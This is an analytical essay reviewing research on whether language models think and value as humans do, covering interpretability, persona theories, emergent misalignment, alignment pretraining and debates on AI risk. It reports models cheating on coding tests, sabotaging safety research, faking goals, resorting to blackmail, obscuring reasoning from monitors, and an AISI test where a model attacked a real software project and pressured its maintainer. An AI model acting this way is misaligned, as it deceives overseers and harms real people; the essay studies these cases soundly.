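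This evidence comes from the models' answers, and a model could give human-like answers even if its internal representations weren't human-like at all. Du and colleagues checked this on two open models by comparing the similarities implied by each model's answers with those in its internal activity. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which takes images. Qwen2-VL's answers also matched human judgements much better (0.70) than its internal activity did (0.42). Llama's answers and internal activity matched human judgements about equally well (0.51 and 0.49).

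Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared language models' internal representations directly with human categories. They ran 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, through more than 40 open models. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each model's representations into as many groups as people had used. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the models reached about 0.55 in their best layers.

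The models did worse *within* categories. People think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers checked whether a model's representation of "robin" was closer to its representation of "bird" than "penguin" was. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. This measurement mostly used the representations at a network's input, before any processing, where subtle knowledge of birds is hard to detect. But the correlations were generally even weaker in the deeper layers that were best at separating categories.

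Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their score adds the number of bits needed to identify an item's group to the spread of items around the centre of their group, and the models' groups scored better than human categories. This result is less telling than it sounds because k-means, which produced the models' groups, minimises that kind of spread. That gave them an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes.

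A more awkward result for the optimists is that Word2Vec and GloVe, simple systems from 2013 and 2014 that learn which words occur near which others, sorted the items about as well as modern language models. If Word2Vec, which nobody would call a mind, can recover categories like "furniture" and "bird", then finding them in a large model is evidence that text contains them, but only weak evidence that the model thinks like the people who wrote it.

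Text also conveys some parts of a concept better than others. Reading about a rose, for example, only partly conveys what it smells like. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The models' ratings were close to people's for features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not for those that do. However, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concepts derived by models trained only to predict text could predict human judgements and aligned closely with patterns of brain activity.

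Yudkowsky's guess that GPT-3 was "incredibly alien" inside looks too strong as a claim about ordinary concepts. But researchers who start from a list of human words can't easily find concepts that people have no word for. Roses and robins are also easier cases than honesty or consent, which matter more for alignment.

### Do separate networks converge?

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world itself favours certain categories. If so, networks with different designs should end up with similar representations. Jha and colleagues tested this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), using models that turn a passage of text into a list of numbers. Lists from different models can't be compared directly, so the researchers trained a translator between them. They never showed it the same passage in both forms, so it had to rely on the overall shape of each model's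 collection of lists. The translated lists reached a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

This supports Pope's claim that training produces only a few kinds of mind, at least for what networks represent. But all of these models learned from human writing, so their shared structure could come from that writing. The models could therefore resemble each other without thinking like the people who wrote it.

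### Adding 36 and 59

To learn how a model works something out, researchers have to follow the computation from input to output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network. The substitute is made up of "features", patterns of activity that each stand for something recognisable. The researchers traced which features influenced which others, then tested the result by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

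When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at once. One estimates the size of the answer. The other works only on the last digits and has something like a memorised entry for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9 gives ends in 5". If the estimate narrows the sum to somewhere between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because it is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

Haiku's explanation of its answer is that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People teach addition this way in school and explain it this way in text. Haiku learned the explanation from such text and learned to add by gradient descent, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method it uses.

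This illustrates point 32 very well, because the written record contained the method of carrying digits and the network learned a different one. It also counts against a general reading of Kulveit's argument that the most efficient way to predict people is often to run the process they ran. Carrying digits is inefficient for a network that does many things in parallel and has a fixed number of steps per token.

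Haiku's method is partly familiar, though. People estimate too, and many know without calculating that the sum of 6 and 9 ends in 5. People also give confident but mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision, which is where Yudkowsky's point about words began. So Haiku's false explanation doesn't by itself set it apart from us, but the steps it takes do.

Other examples from the same paper look more like human thinking. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Haiku first activates features for Texas and then reaches Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", Haiku activated "rabbit" as a candidate rhyme before it began the second line, and wrote the line to end with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.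 A human poet might well work the same way. But Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they could follow may be the ones that most resemble human thinking.

More recent work suggests that networks are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. It disputes the standard view that a single neuron mixes several unrelated concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), by Anthropic researchers, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

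Readable features help anyone who wants to inspect a model, and they count against the view that its contents are beyond human understanding. But they don't show that the model works as people do. An engineer can read every part of a pocket calculator's circuit, yet no person adds that way. Each feature in Haiku's addition is readable too, and researchers learned by reading them that the model wasn't using the schoolbook method.

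### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model of human thinking by training a language model to predict what people do. They further trained Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological theories did in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story, and its internal activity predicted brain scans better than the original Llama's did.

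A model can match people's behaviour without matching the process that produces it. Centaur closely matches human behaviour, but Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that it is not a working model of the mind. People can hold about seven digits in short-term memory, while Centaur could recall 256. It had learned which choices people make without acquiring the limits that help produce those choices.

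Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed a task's instructions or replaced them with an order to give one fixed answer. Centaur did worse, but it still often predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. A person who understood the new order would have followed it. Centaur was apparently relying in part on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices, as you can guess someone's next move in a simple game from their habits without knowing the rules.

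Centaur's results on brain scans and new cover stories are not trivial, and it may still help psychologists find patterns that their theories miss. But Centaur was trained directly on human decisions, in far more detail than ordinary text provides, and it still reached many of the right answers in ways that people don't. In this it resembles Yudkowsky's actress, who can play a character's mistakes without being prone to them.

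### Reasoning in words

Reasoning models are the best evidence that language models work things out as people do. They write out a chain of thought, a long passage of reasoning, before they answer, and every token they write becomes input for the next. A carried digit written there is therefore part of the computation, unlike the one in the explanation Haiku gave after answering. Christiano proposed testing whether a model does better when it works through human steps than when it answers directly. Models plainly do better this way on hard mathematics and programming, so some of the ability of current systems comes from the human habit of working in steps, which they picked up from text.

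Reinforcement learning then changes how models write their reasoning. Developers usually score only the final answer, so wording that helps the model reach it survives even if no reader could follow it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way in 2025, without first giving it examples of reasoning to imitate, the model mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language when it trained the successor, R1, and found that this slightly lowered performance. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in its reasoning in senses that don't match ordinary English.

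Developers could train the reasoning to read well, but then a model might learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else. Pachocki explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning for this reason. The essay shares Yudkowsky's word "alien" and part of his argument. It says that machine intelligence comes from a "fundamentally different process", so we can't assume that it generalises as people do. By itself that argument is no stronger than it was in 2022, since different processes can arrive at similar results. Haiku's addition and o3's private vocabulary are better evidence, because they show differences in how the models work things out.

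Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on written reasoning. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Their private reasoning also increasingly blends with their messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. As pretraining improves, newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

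## Do human values carry over from the text into what models do?

Both sides accept that a language model can usually tell what most people would think of an action. They disagree about whether that knowledge guides what the model does, and whether it still will after developers train the model with reinforcement learning to succeed at long, difficult tasks.

### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give the fullest account of how values could get from text into behaviour in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that if a story has Linda asking her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes to continue it well. In their account, pretraining teaches the model to do this for a vast range of characters, or personas, including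 real people, fictional villains and robots. Post-training then picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

Much of this is in janus's essay on simulators, and Marks and colleagues claim no originality for it. But they use it to predict that training a model to give a particular answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way, on all topics and not only the one used in training. In one experiment they cite, a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

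Some of the characters come from stories about AI. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, mentioning a secret goal the model had to hide, and the model continued with "making paperclips". That is the usual goal of the runaway AI in thought experiments, and it is hard to see how Claude's training could have rewarded it.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view, the network is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from horror fiction, which has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. On another, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In an intermediate case, post-training might build a crude switch that selects whichever character keeps a user talking. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

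One of their tests is hard to reconcile with the strictest operating-system view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message announcing a coin flip, where heads meant a task the model tends to prefer and tails a harmful one it tends to avoid. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variants of the test, the underlying pretrained network usually gave each side about even odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user. Still, this preference is hardly alien, since people generally don't want to help poison a city either.

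Reinforcement learning is the main threat to this account. Networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level with no human games to copy, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without any character behind it. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could produce some of this behaviour in language models too. They add that the account didn't seem to predict Claude's behaviour any worse in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they didn't measure this, and they work on the product.

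### Bad code and bad character

The best-known evidence for the persona account is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some of them in favour of AI enslaving humanity. The original GPT-4o gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

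Optimists can point out that security holes have no logical connection to enslaving humanity. People connect the two because someone who quietly sabotages your program is probably not a nice person, and the model learned this connection from us. A learner with no human notion of character would have learned only to write bad code. The teaching examples support this, since the code was much the same and only its meaning had changed. OpenAI researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls the effect and is active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters.

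Pessimists can also correctly point out that the developers trained for one thing and got another, and that a few thousand examples were enough to turn a polite assistant into a villain. The experiment is good evidence that human concepts shape how a model's behaviour spreads to new situations. But those concepts include villainy, so it is not much comfort that the model's bad behaviour is recognisably human.

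Few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating the test instead of doing the task, happens in ordinary reinforcement learning. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers studied its effects by giving a model documents describing ways to cheat, then training it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned privately about faking good goals in half of its answers.

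The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as before, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who is praised for playing a bully in a school play and learns acting rather than bullying.

Pope's advice not to reward an AI for bad actions looks sound, but failing to follow it is more harmful than he suggested, because rewarding one kind of cheating can change the model's whole character. Developers can limit the damage by changing what the cheating implies about the model, if they know it is happening.

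### Changing the stories about AI

If the Assistant is built from characters in the training text, then different text should produce a different Assistant. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained versions of a model on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. They removed most discussion of AI from the text for one version. They gave two others extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well (for one version) or badly (for the other).

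The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. They had based the extra documents on the scenarios drawn from articles and podcasts. The scenarios drawn from textbooks had no matching documents, so the models' choices in those show whether the effect spreads to situations the documents didn't cover.

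| Material about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing between two options would pick the misaligned one half the time. The model trained on ordinary web text was already close to that rate, and the extra bad stories only brought it to half. The good stories had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios.

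The effect also persisted after post-training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories still chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad stories behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned more about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

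This is the most direct support so far for Millidge's hope that developers can choose a model's values by choosing its text, but it has two large gaps. First, the models picked between two written options, which measures what they expect an AI assistant to do more than what they would do with real tools and a task to finish. Second, their post-training consisted of imitating good conversations and learning from pairs of better and worse answers, without the heavy reinforcement learning that worries the pessimists.

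### An attack on a real person

Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable Anthropic model, has been through modern post-training. In July 2026 it had real tools in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test ran with internet access on and the safeguards that normally limit hacking off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. AISI (2026) concluded that no real-world harm resulted.

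AISI's researchers then replayed the scenario in simulation. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

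The episode is an unusually clear case of a model that knows what people value and doesn't act on it. The justifications Mythos 5 gave were invalid, and they look more like excuses for finishing the task than honest mistakes, even though its reasoning frequently included the claim that the whole thing was a simulation. A model can therefore have the concept of harming a stranger, apply it correctly when someone asks, and continue with the task anyway. This doesn't show an alien mind, because people make excuses of this kind all the time.

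Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains it. The newer models may have behaved better because they believed nothing was real, although Mythos 5 had treated the same belief as a reason to attack.

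### Strange drives

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce high scores. They expect the result to be worthless to us once the AI is powerful enough to get what it most wants. The friendly behaviour of today's models doesn't reassure them, because developers trained the models until they sounded friendly. In an online appendix, they list cases they think fit the theory, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

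Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that every item on the list is "distinctly human, not alien", since even Hitler was a person. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, and open by mentioning critics who think their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They complain that the book's main chapter on misaligned motives relies on fables and contains almost no research on real models. They add that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill everyone.

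They compare the book's distrust of friendly AI to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everybody, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is circular, because we trust the colleague based on what we know about people, and whether that knowledge applies to a language model is the question in dispute.

Their complaint about evidence is stronger. If friendliness and blackmail both count as confirming a theory, neither is much evidence of whether it is true. Most of the examples in the appendix are also better described as "human" than "alien", although cheating on coding tasks probably comes at least as much from a badly designed score as from anything in the text.

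### Byrnes on imitation and success

Byrnes's version of pessimism is easier to test. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he agrees with the optimists that Claude's apparent niceness is real evidence about Claude. When people are nice, it usually isn't part of a ruthless scheme, and the same holds for a model that imitates their text. He expects this to become less true as training relies less on imitation.

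Byrnes sorts a pretrained model's behaviour into niceness that stays nice, niceness that would turn treacherous given the chance, and general grumpiness and incoherence. Training on human ratings removes most of the grumpiness but leaves the two kinds of niceness in the proportion the text supplied, because raters can't tell them apart. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then rewards success by any means, and he expects the treacherous share to grow. He drew these shares as an illustration without measuring them, though he cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

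He also attributes about 99% of today's skilful behaviour to imitation. He supports this with made-up probabilities that a network will produce a hard mathematical proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, and 30% after all the reinforcement learning. Measured in bits, pretraining contributes log₂(10⁴⁷), or about 156, and everything afterwards contributes log₂(300), or about 8. Pretraining's share is therefore about 95% rather than 99%, but the difference hardly matters because the figures are invented. The bigger problem is that most of the 156 bits must come from learning to write intelligible mathematics at all, so the count is weak evidence about which stage of training determines what a model is trying to do.

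*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) presents a dilemma about language models. If they keep getting their abilities from imitation, they will never go far beyond what people have written, and some other kind of AI will overtake them. If someone gets them to go far beyond it, that will be because they have learned to search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. Byrnes calls this consequentialism and thinks it makes an AI ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

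Language models have since produced groundbreaking mathematics, which makes the limit on imitation seem less certain. But Byrnes sets a higher bar. He imagines sealing millions of models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find a new civilisation's worth of science. Something in the box would have to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that only a test of results could do that without errors piling up, and that the influence of human text would fade over the centuries.

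A commenter replied that humanity has already been through such a box. People pursued results for thousands of years and kept their social instincts, so a model that had picked up something like those instincts from text might keep them too. Byrnes answered that models can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new subject, but not the process by which Joe learns. His answer is about what models can do, and it doesn't show that a model would lose the instincts if it did learn to learn. But the commenter, who was deliberately arguing the optimists' side, also thought developers would probably lose them by accident.

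### Does strangeness mean danger?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, examined the book's argument in a December 2025 talk. He finds it plausible that AI motives will be partly alien, partly because of the peculiar private vocabulary in o3's reasoning. Like Pope, he also thinks human concepts are available to shape those motives. But his main objection applies even if the motives turn out strange.

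Adding a faint pattern, invisible to us, to a picture of a gorilla can make an image classifier label it a school bus, yet classifiers do well on most new pictures. An AI with odd motives will likewise behave oddly on *some* inputs, but it doesn't follow that those will be the inputs that matter, or that the AI will try to seize power. Carlsmith thinks the book skips this step because its argument concerns an AI that rules the universe unchecked, and he wouldn't trust a human in that role either. Developers need an AI that follows instructions safely, and he knows of no argument that slightly wrong values would prevent this.

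He added that capable models ought by now to be reasoning that they are aliens, want nothing that humans want and should therefore take over, but he had not seen one do so. The AISI incident seven months later isn't an example of this reasoning, since Mythos 5 was apparently just trying to complete its task. It does show a failure in a setting that matters, because it involved a real person.

An audience member raised a harder problem. A classifier only labels the image it is given, but a powerful AI may search through a huge number of plans for the best one. Even two people who agree about everyday life could disagree sharply about the plans such a search finds, because it favours extreme options. Carlsmith agreed that this was a good reason to worry. He hopes that an AI could treat its limits as a filter on actions instead of a quantity to maximise, like an honest person who won't tell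 a lie today even if refusing means telling five later.

Byrnes doubts that such limits would survive training that rewards results. He thinks such training tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". If the score drops only when a rater notices a lie, a model will score the same under either rule until it finds a lie that no rater would catch.
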